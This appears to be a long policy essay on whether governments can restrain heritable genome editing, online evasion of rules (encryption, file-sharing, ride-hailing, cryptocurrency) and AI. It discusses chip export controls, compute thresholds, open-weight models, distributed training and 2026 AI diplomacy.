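Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so that a child's descendants can inherit the change. No worldwide treaty forbids it, but almost all governments have refused to permit it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey by Baylis and three colleagues, found that 75 of 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited it and that none expressly allowed it.

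Enforcement is up to each country. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years and fined him three million yuan for creating the first gene-edited babies, as Baylis (2020) recounts in *On her book Altered Inheritance*. In 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov announced that he would edit embryos too, at first for resistance to HIV and later to prevent a form of inherited deafness. The head of the World Health Organization called on governments not to allow such work, and Russia replied that it would not approve the work. Baylis, who sat on the committee that had recommended the appeal, describes the episode in Carnegie Council's *Gene Editing, Slow Science, & Public Empowerment, with Françoise Baylis* (2019).

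China punished He Jiankui for his experiment, and Russia turned down the next scientist who volunteered. By Gardner's reasoning, the first breach should have made other countries more eager to follow. These responses are evidence that restraint does not automatically collapse after one breach. However, He's experiment gave China no advantage that a rival needed to match, and governments have so far given up nothing that would have benefited their workers or soldiers.

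The agreement is also narrower than it looks. Baylis said in 2019 that almost everyone opposed making edited babies "at this moment in time", and the moratorium she supported might have lasted five years. Project Syndicate's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* argued in 2020 that the older consensus against ever making such changes had already collapsed, and that scientists were mostly planning how to proceed. A more recent advocate, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*, calls waiting for global consensus a "fantasy". If editing becomes safe, many governments may allow it to prevent disease, which will make it harder to tell whether a rival is also using it for enhancement.

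### AI diplomacy in autumn 2026

AI offers a fast military and economic advantage, and its software is hard to inspect, so by Haiden's reasoning it should be among the hardest technologies to restrain. The diplomacy of autumn 2026 mostly supports this, though governments have talked about AI a great deal.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said both leaders wanted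 humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement contained this agreement, according to a Voice of America report on the talks that month.

An unwritten understanding can still be useful, because it gives officers on both sides something to appeal to in a crisis. But it doesn't define involvement, so an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice could count as involved in every decision. Neither government could easily check what the other's software does without seeing military secrets, a difficulty that also helped defeat the biological weapons protocol. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

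Wider agreements have trouble attracting the countries that matter most. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Much as Haiden would expect, the two leading powers, the United States and China, did not sign even this weak text, and neither did Google or Meta (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

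Two further proposals aim to include them. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), though he cannot make any country accept it. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the prime minister's office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks would matter most, because a rival state has little reason to trust a promise of human control that it cannot verify.

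Fear of a German bomb led the United States to build its own, and a government that fears a rival's AI or enhanced soldiers has the same reason to pay for research, buy the results and keep them secret. Rivalry thus leads states to sponsor powerful technologies and makes them less willing to restrain what they sponsor. States can still keep a lasting role by making rules, for instance about secrecy or which chips and models companies may export. But such rules mainly keep a technology from rivals, while Hughes wanted a state that would also protect people from what their own government and its contractors were building.

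## Decentralised adoption

Inequality, fear of catastrophe, distrust and rivalry can all make people want rules about a technology, but governments may still be unable to enforce those rules against millions of people who would rather ignore them. Since the late 1980s, some writers have predicted that computers would make this kind of mass evasion possible. This forecast is easier to check than most in the dispute because people have had more than thirty years to evade rules online.

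### From crypto-anarchy to evasive entrepreneurs

In the boldest version of this argument, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1988) argues that a government cannot tax or regulate trade if it cannot see who is trading. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a password. If a network also relays each message through many computers, nobody can trace it, and two people can sign a contract without learning each other's legal names. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, read the manifesto aloud in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to protect privacy with code instead of laws.

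May wrote that many of the state's concerns "will be valid" and that anonymous markets would make assassination and extortion easier to buy. He thought the technology would spread anyway.

John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996 in protest at a new American telecommunications law. He told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear", because law depends on physical coercion and online identities have no bodies to coerce. But he added that people online would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This concedes a lot in the present dispute, because brain implants and edited genes are inside bodies.

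In 2009 the investor Peter Thiel wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible, and that libertarians should seek "an escape from politics in all its forms". He suggested they look for it in cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea. He had earlier co-founded PayPal, which initially aimed to create a world currency that no government controlled.

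Thiel rejected the idea that technology guarantees freedom, which he called "technological utopianism". He instead described "a deadly race between politics and technology", and granted that an escape into cyberspace might be "more imaginary than real". Foresight Institute's *Mindsteading* applied the idea of a race to nanotechnology and AI, and recommended helping the technology side because one person can achieve more in technology than in politics. If either side could win the race, people have a reason to work hard, but a victory for technology isn't inevitable.

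The most moderate version comes from the policy analyst Adam Thierer. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (Thierer, 2020) describes "technological civil disobedience", in which people use technology to disobey laws that they find offensive, expensive or just annoying. Thierer expects more "innovation arbitrage", a form of exit in which innovators move to whichever jurisdiction treats them best. He also thinks that technology changes faster than law, so by the time legislators understand a product, the public relies on it and will not give it up. In his view, stricter enforcement may only produce more evasion.

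His publisher, the Cato Institute, goes further and calls efforts to control the flow of information and money "increasingly futile". Thierer says he is not a crypto-anarchist, and he expects governments to fight back, sometimes effectively. He hopes evasion will push them towards more flexible rules, such as industry standards and official guidance, backed by ordinary lawsuits over harm. If he is right, the state will keep regulating in the long run, but less strictly.

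### Too many people to punish

A model by the economist Gary Becker (1968) can put the forecast into numbers. In it, people break a rule when the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment. Suppose a government bans a device worth $2,000 a year to each user. The fine is $50,000, and the agency can pursue 1,000 cases a year.

| People breaking the rule | Chance of punishment in a year | Expected penalty | Worth it for $2,000? |
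|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | $5,000 | No |
| 25,000 | 4% | $2,000 | Break-even |
| 100,000 | 1% | $500 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $50 | Yes |

If N people break the rule and the agency can pursue K of them, with a fine of F each, the expected penalty per person is K × F / N. This falls below the benefit b of breaking the rule once N exceeds K × F / b, which is 25,000 here.

A rule can therefore hold for years and then collapse, with no change in the law or the agency's budget. While few people break it, each runs a high risk, which gives others good reason not to join them. But a popular app can gain 30,000 users in a weekend, and if that many people start breaking the rule at once, none of them has a reason to stop.

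To deter a million people, the agency would have to pursue 40,000 cases a year or raise the fine to $2 million, which hardly anyone could pay. Real agencies often have far less capacity than this imaginary one. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) reports that American prosecutors charged 94 defendants under the main federal hacking law in 2004, although every computer on the internet was under frequent attack.

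But technology can also make cases cheaper to bring. Speed cameras let police in England and Wales deal with more than two million drivers a year. An agency can also concentrate its effort, as Mark Kleiman, an expert on crime policy, argued in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009). If it announces that it will bring all 1,000 cases in one city with 10,000 users, each user there faces an expected penalty of $5,000, and most should stop. The agency can then move to the next city, as long as people in the first believe it will come back.

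The model also assumes that people obey only out of fear. Many people obey laws they could safely break, especially laws they consider fair, so a popular rule would probably collapse more slowly than the model predicts.

### Regulating the few

The main reply to May and Barlow is that governments can regulate what people do online through intermediaries, without having to catch the users. In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Goldsmith and Wu (2006) point out that people online depend on internet providers, search engines and payment companies, which have offices, money and staff that a government can reach.

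Controlling the few companies that users depend on makes the users who get around them easier to deter. Suppose the million users in the example depend on five companies, each of which earns $20 million a year from them. The agency can easily watch five companies, and a near-certain fine of $50 million would persuade each one to stop. Some users will find a way around the companies, but if that costs nine out of ten users more than $2,000 in money and trouble, only 100,000 will continue. Each of them now faces an expected fine of $500 instead of $50, so anyone whose workaround costs more than $1,500 also gives up, and the risk to the rest rises again.

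Goldsmith and Wu's best-known example is a French case against Yahoo, which let people in France see auctions of Nazi goods that French law prohibited. In 2000 a judge ordered the company to block French visitors. Yahoo had said it could not do this without taking the auctions down everywhere, but it had assets in France that the court could seize. Movius (2007), in a review of the book, notes that Yahoo removed the auctions worldwide, including in the United States, where they were legal. A country with a strict law can therefore sometimes impose it on people elsewhere, which is the opposite of what innovation arbitrage would lead us to expect.

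A company also tried to escape state control by running a data haven from Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower six miles off the English coast. Kerr reports that it failed partly because no one would cooperate with businesses based there. Being outside a country's territory does little for a company that still needs banks and network connections inside it.

Users can get around many of these controls, but Goldsmith and Wu answer that controls "need not be perfect to be effective". Movius thinks this dismisses the users who evade them too quickly, since how many there are and what they do is important evidence about who has power. Kerr finds Goldsmith and Wu's book persuasive as a rebuttal of Barlow, but thinks its examples favour the state and lists nine that don't. For instance, two-thirds of email was spam, and Americans were spending about $6 billion a year on illegal online gambling.

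Kerr suggests that a law's success online depends on whom it targets, how much compliance it needs, who is ahead in the technical arms race, and how much money and political support enforcement takes. The compliance needed matters especially for powerful technologies, because a ban on home-made plagues could fail if one person breaks it, whereas copyright can survive millions of pirates as long as enough people still pay.

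### Encryption

Encryption was May's own test case. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case.

The government also tried to create a control point inside the machines. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* describes the National Security Agency's attempts to introduce the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted people's communications but let the government decrypt them. Few people wanted it, and the policy failed. In 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits too.

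May's side won, though perhaps not for the reason May gave. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was industry's warning that the policy would hold back American technology companies in world markets. According to New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history*, policymakers had accepted by the end of the decade that strong encryption was good for the economy, security and civil liberties. On these accounts, the government came to want a different policy, though the spread of PGP must have made this easier.

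Governments have since returned to the subject. *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (Schneier, 2026) explains that Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows secret orders requiring technology companies to change their services to help investigators. Apple received one about a feature that stores the keys to users' files only on their own devices, so that Apple cannot read the files. It withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a tribunal confirmed the order's existence in November 2026 but will not consider whether it is lawful until 2027. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain has narrowed its demand to British users and that Apple is challenging that too.

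One order to one company thus removed strong protection from users across Britain, much as Goldsmith and Wu would predict. But they can still encrypt files with free software before storing them, which fits May's view. How much this matters depends on whether criminals bother to do it. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services.

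The European Union has so far been more cautious. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from a law on detecting child abuse material. The talks were due to end on 8 December 2026, but *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that important points were still open a week earlier.

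### File-sharing

File-sharing programs let people copy music directly from one another's computers. The first popular one, Napster, relied on a central directory, so record companies could shut it down by suing a single firm. Grokster's software worked without a central directory, but the company had encouraged piracy, and in 2005 the Supreme Court held it liable. Many people switched to BitTorrent, a method that any programmer can build into software, so suing one company would not shut it down.

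The record industry also brought legal claims against about 35,000 individual Americans between 2003 and 2008, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. If 20 million people were sharing files and a typical settlement was $4,000, the expected penalty was about $1.40 per person a year. Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* quotes Barlow as saying, with some justification, that property online "has been hammered". He also admitted that the outcome "wasn't a slam dunk" and had needed activists.

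Copyright survived anyway, mostly because paying became easier. Apple's iTunes and later Spotify offered nearly all music cheaply, so people gained less from piracy. The recorded music industry's worldwide revenue more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, though this followed a long decline. But these services needed licences from the record companies, so copyright law still determined who got paid.

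American law has recently weakened at this control point. Record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 copyright notices about its subscribers in roughly two years, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), and a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it intends the infringement, and that knowing about it is not enough. This loss of control was a legal choice, because Cox could have cut off the subscribers and the court decided that copyright law did not make it liable for failing to.

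Congress may restore some of that control. In September 2026 members introduced two bills that would let courts order providers to block foreign pirate sites. *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* (Van der Sar) compares them. One covers large virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer elsewhere. The other leaves out companies that provide only VPNs, so a user could get around a block by paying for one. In Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the second bill's sponsors emphasise its safeguards and say that earlier proposals threatened free speech. According to *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* (Mullin 2026), Barlow's old organisation, the EFF, still opposes the whole approach.

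### Ride-hailing

Uber is probably the best example of Thierer's evasive entrepreneur. San Francisco ordered it to stop in 2010, soon after its launch, but it kept operating. It later used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers and show them cars that did not exist. By the time many cities decided what to do, voters were using the service and did not want to lose it.

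California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies in 2013, and nearly every American state passed its own law within a few years. These laws generally require insurance and background checks for drivers but, unlike many taxi rules, don't limit the number of cars. The companies' evasion of the old rules changed the law much as Thierer would wish, but the states still regulated them.

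Other governments conceded less. France banned Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, and in 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that Uber was a transport company, which left member states free to regulate it as one. Uber's international headquarters was in the Netherlands, so Denmark obtained records of drivers' earnings through the Dutch tax authority and prosecuted drivers. Uber left Denmark in 2017 and returned in 2025 in partnership with a licensed taxi company.

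The Danish drivers would have been much harder to catch if they had taken cash on the street. An app that lets thousands of drivers break a rule together also records every trip, so a government that obtains the records can find all of the drivers.

### Cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, which began in 2009, came much closer to May's design. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared ledger, no company runs it, and people can hold and send money without giving a name. In 2021, China banned trading and mining, the computing work that maintains the ledger. Cambridge researchers estimated that in early 2022 China still had about a fifth of the world's mining.

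Most people, though, buy and sell through exchanges, which are companies. In 2023 Binance, the largest, pleaded guilty in the United States to violating money-laundering laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder went to prison for four months, but President Trump later pardoned him. The ledger is also public, so investigators can follow coins for years. In 2022 American officials seized about $3.6 billion in bitcoin that a hacker had stolen in 2016.

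Governments have had more trouble controlling software that no company runs. Tornado Cash, a program that mixes many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, runs without an operator. In 2022 the US Treasury barred Americans from using it. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, since nobody owned the code or could change it, and the Treasury withdrew the ban. Prosecutors also pursued the developers, and in 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but the program kept running.

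Cryptocurrency has nevertheless become more closely tied to the state. The European Union now licenses exchanges. A 2025 US law regulates stablecoins, tokens whose value is fixed to an ordinary currency, and requires issuers to be able to freeze them when the authorities lawfully order it. Nearly all stablecoins track the US dollar, so they rely on a state's currency rather than replacing it. PayPal has offered a stablecoin since 2023.

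In all four cases, governments enforced their rules best where most users relied on a company, and worst where people could run the software themselves. Convenience kept most users with companies, but that helps only when a rule still works if some people evade it. An open-weight AI model on a home computer, a gene therapy that someone injects at home or a machine that could make its own parts would leave fewer companies to regulate, and a few evaders might do far more harm than a few music pirates.

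### Unenforceable or unnecessary

People who expect the state to lose control often add that its rules won't be needed, which is a separate claim. A rule is unenforceable if a government can't get enough people to obey it without unacceptable expense or harm. It is unnecessary if people would be no worse off without it.

Taxi licensing partly supports both claims. Many passengers decided that a map, a fixed price and other customers' ratings protected them well enough. Limits on the number of cabs had mainly protected the owners of existing cabs. But laws against hacking are still needed, even though they are very hard to enforce. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea, where American police cannot arrest anyone. May made this distinction himself when he predicted markets for assassination but accepted that governments would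 be right to worry about them.

Mass disobedience shows that people find a rule burdensome, which may be useful for a legislator to know. It doesn't show that the rule is worthless, because the benefits may go to someone else. Suppose each of the million users gains $2,000 from the banned device but does $3,000 of harm, spread over the other users. Each still gains by using it, because the expected fine is only $50. But each also suffers about $3,000 of harm from the others, so on average each ends up $1,000 worse off than if the ban had worked, a total loss of $1 billion.

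Thierer accepts that the most serious risks need formal regulation, and he expects people to evade sensible rules less often than foolish ones. This second claim is plausible when a rule protects the person who obeys it, as a safety standard for implants would, but less so when the rule protects strangers.

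## Artificial intelligence: where control is possible and how long it lasts

Governments could regulate file-sharing services and cryptocurrency exchanges when most users depended on a few companies. Similarly, only a few developers make the most powerful AI models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. But a finished model is a file of numbers, which people can copy as easily as a song. A government's control over AI therefore depends on the stage at which it acts.

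| Stage | Main actors | What a government can see or block | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | A handful of companies | Exports of chips and of the machines that make them | Smuggling, front companies, home-made substitutes |
| Data centres | Perhaps a few dozen owners of very large sites | Buildings, permits, power supply | Renting abroad or through a subsidiary |
| Frontier training runs | Perhaps a dozen developers | Whatever it makes developers report | Staying below the reporting threshold, scattering the machines |
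| Model weights | One holder if closed, anyone if open | Release, but not copies already made | Theft, copying |
| Use | Many millions of people | Requests that pass through a company's servers | Running an open-weight model |

### Chips, buildings and training runs

Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet light machines that factories use to print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Three other companies make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need. A competitor would need years and many billions of dollars to replace any of these suppliers.

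The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one of its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. The American rules carry criminal penalties, but the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. China is working on substitutes, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

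A government can also loosen its own control. The same month, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

Training a frontier model takes many chips. By 2025, the largest training runs had passed 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 needs about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for about 100 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. With cooling, the chips would use about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes.

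The chips also have to combine their results at every step before starting the next, which is easiest with very fast links on a single site. Cost and communication together explain why so few organisations train frontier models. They also make the sites easy to find, since a data centre of this size needs a large grid connection and is visible in satellite photographs. But nobody outside can tell whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, a government must send inspectors or require the developer to report it.

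### How a threshold decays

Governments have often used the number of computing operations in a training run to decide which AI developers must report. President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in a law that year. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

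A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) report in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who gave a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

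If an ability needs C operations today and the halving time is h months, it needs C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. The table shows how the number of operations falls over five years for an ability that needs 10^26 at the start.

| Halving time | Operations needed after five years | H100 chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.4 × 10^22 | 7 |
| 8 months | 5.5 × 10^23 | 160 |
| 14 months | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1,500 |

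If the computing requirement halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 180 in five years. The 160 chips would fill 20 servers, which a company could keep in one room, and the run would cost less than $1 million. A regulator that asked only about runs above 10^26 operations would not learn of this run.

The eight-month figure may overstate the pace of progress for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the improvement they could explain came from one design change, the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing used. Small models had improved much more slowly. The computing requirement may therefore fall more slowly once it is low.

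The number of operations used in training is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do, because developers can improve a model after training. Bullock and colleagues cite a review of such improvements, which include giving a model tools or having it choose among several answers. Most of those studied raised performance at least as much as using five times the training computing would have, often for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall below a threshold of 10^26, but with a fivefold improvement it could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

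A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but it would have to halve it every eight months to keep catching the same ability, and within a few years it would be supervising universities and small companies. It could instead raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. That would leave only a few developers to watch, but the rule would no longer cover smaller runs that produce abilities that had been at the frontier a few years earlier.

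### Models that nobody can recall

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a disk the size of a paperback. A developer that keeps the only copy can monitor users, close their accounts or withdraw the model. It loses these powers over any copy that other people download, because that copy can run without contacting the developer. A court could order a website to delete the file, but people would still have their own copies, some of them modified and renamed.

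The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned about Chinese open-weight models in a joint report in November. Their Republican chairmen recalled that Congress had funded a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks. They expect models to be much harder to trace than this equipment, because an inspector can find a radio on a mobile phone mast, but a model may be inside another company's product under another name. They add that removing a model's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

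Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In August 2025 it found that a single gaming chip costing about $2,500 could run open models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

In a more recent example from the chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The comparison covers one skill, and the chairmen were arguing for action against Chinese models, but a short delay matters most for this kind of skill.

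Closed models can also lose their lead through ordinary use, even if their weights stay secure. According to the chairmen, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce the models' abilities.

Governments keep some control over how people use open models, because the larger models need expensive hardware that most companies prefer to rent. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US-based provider's servers, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so a ban on such payments would not affect it. But Congress could forbid Airbnb to use the models. Congress could do much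 less about a criminal abroad, such as whoever reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks that autumn.

### Training on scattered machines

People might also avoid attention by training a model on machines in many places. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the machines to combine their results at every step. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before combining its changes with those of the other groups, which reduces communication about 500-fold.

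In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 1/1,700 of 10^26.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest scattered training runs were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs but had been growing about 20-fold a year. If that growth continued and frontier runs grew fivefold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. That is unlikely, because fast growth is much easier from a small base, and scattered projects would need as many chips as the richest companies in the world to catch up. But they don't need to catch up to escape a fixed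 threshold, or to reproduce an ability that has become much cheaper.

### The frontier stays expensive

The methods that let a small company reproduce an old model also let a rich company spend what it saves on a better one. Bullock and colleagues cite an Epoch analysis that found training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations likely to be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the most immediate limits. Even if each operation cost a tenth as much as in the $140 million example, such a run would cost almost $30 billion. Few organisations could afford this, and none could easily hide the power stations it would need. A government may therefore be able to supervise the most advanced models for a long time, even as it gradually loses control of older abilities.

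How quickly the state loses control of an ability depends on who can supply it. Suppose an ability needs 10^26 operations when it first appears, and small groups can afford 10^23. If the requirement halves every eight months, it reaches their level after 8 × log2(1,000), or about 80 months, which is nearly seven years. But if a large developer publishes an equally capable model after five months, the small groups don't have to train anything. Open releases therefore end control much sooner than falling computing requirements do. A small number of companies, with most of the leading ones in China, decide whether to make these releases, and governments can influence their decisions.

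Whether controlling the frontier is enough depends on how dangerous the older abilities are. A few months' delay is useful if defenders use the newest models to repair software before attackers have an open model that finds the same weaknesses. But a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus would remain dangerous however far the frontier advanced, unless newer models helped produce a good defence.

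### Rules and promises in 2026

Only some of the year's most prominent measures were binding:

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|
| US limits on chip exports | Yes, with criminal penalties |
| China's interim registration of AI exports | Yes |
| China's draft list of controlled technologies | Not until the ministries adopt it |
| White House Accord and its deadlines | No, the companies' promises are voluntary |
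| House chairmen's report | No, it only makes recommendations |
| US request to pause cryptography research | No known legal force, and the agency disputes the reports |

China is best placed to stop open releases, but so far it has mostly sought to be informed of them. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to competition with Washington, while the commerce ministry also cited the danger of misuse by non-state groups.

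*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's explanation. Companies would be barred from exporting AI technology for generating malicious code, and would need a licence to export AI that helps to find weaknesses in software. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website or an app would not.

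Xie and Huang report that, under the draft, open model releases would get nearly automatic licences and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The exemption would barely reduce China's control, because it could not recall that technology anyway. But companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. By 22 October DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). China is letting these models through, but registration would allow it to start refusing them just before publication, the last moment at which a government can stop a model from spreading.

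China's courts can also influence what developers do. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care, relative to users, as their systems become more autonomous.

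The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four commitments: controls on what models do during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by independent board members. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

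*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies accepted two deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that missed a deadline might anger the president but would not be fined.

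Trump's statements make it hard to predict what would anger him. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His tone has changed more than his policy, which has consistently avoided new binding rules for American developers. A White House framework for national AI policy (2026) was still a proposal in July.

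Congress has not stopped American companies from using Chinese open models either. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the House chairmen recommended barring the models from federal contract work. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill might make American companies less dependent on China, but it would also add more models that no government can recall.

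### The request to pause cryptography research

The most forceful American intervention reported in 2026 was informal. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies agreed to pause.

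The New York Times also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

The two companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December, without mentioning a request or announcing a pause (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. But they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from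 making similar discoveries. Three days later the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

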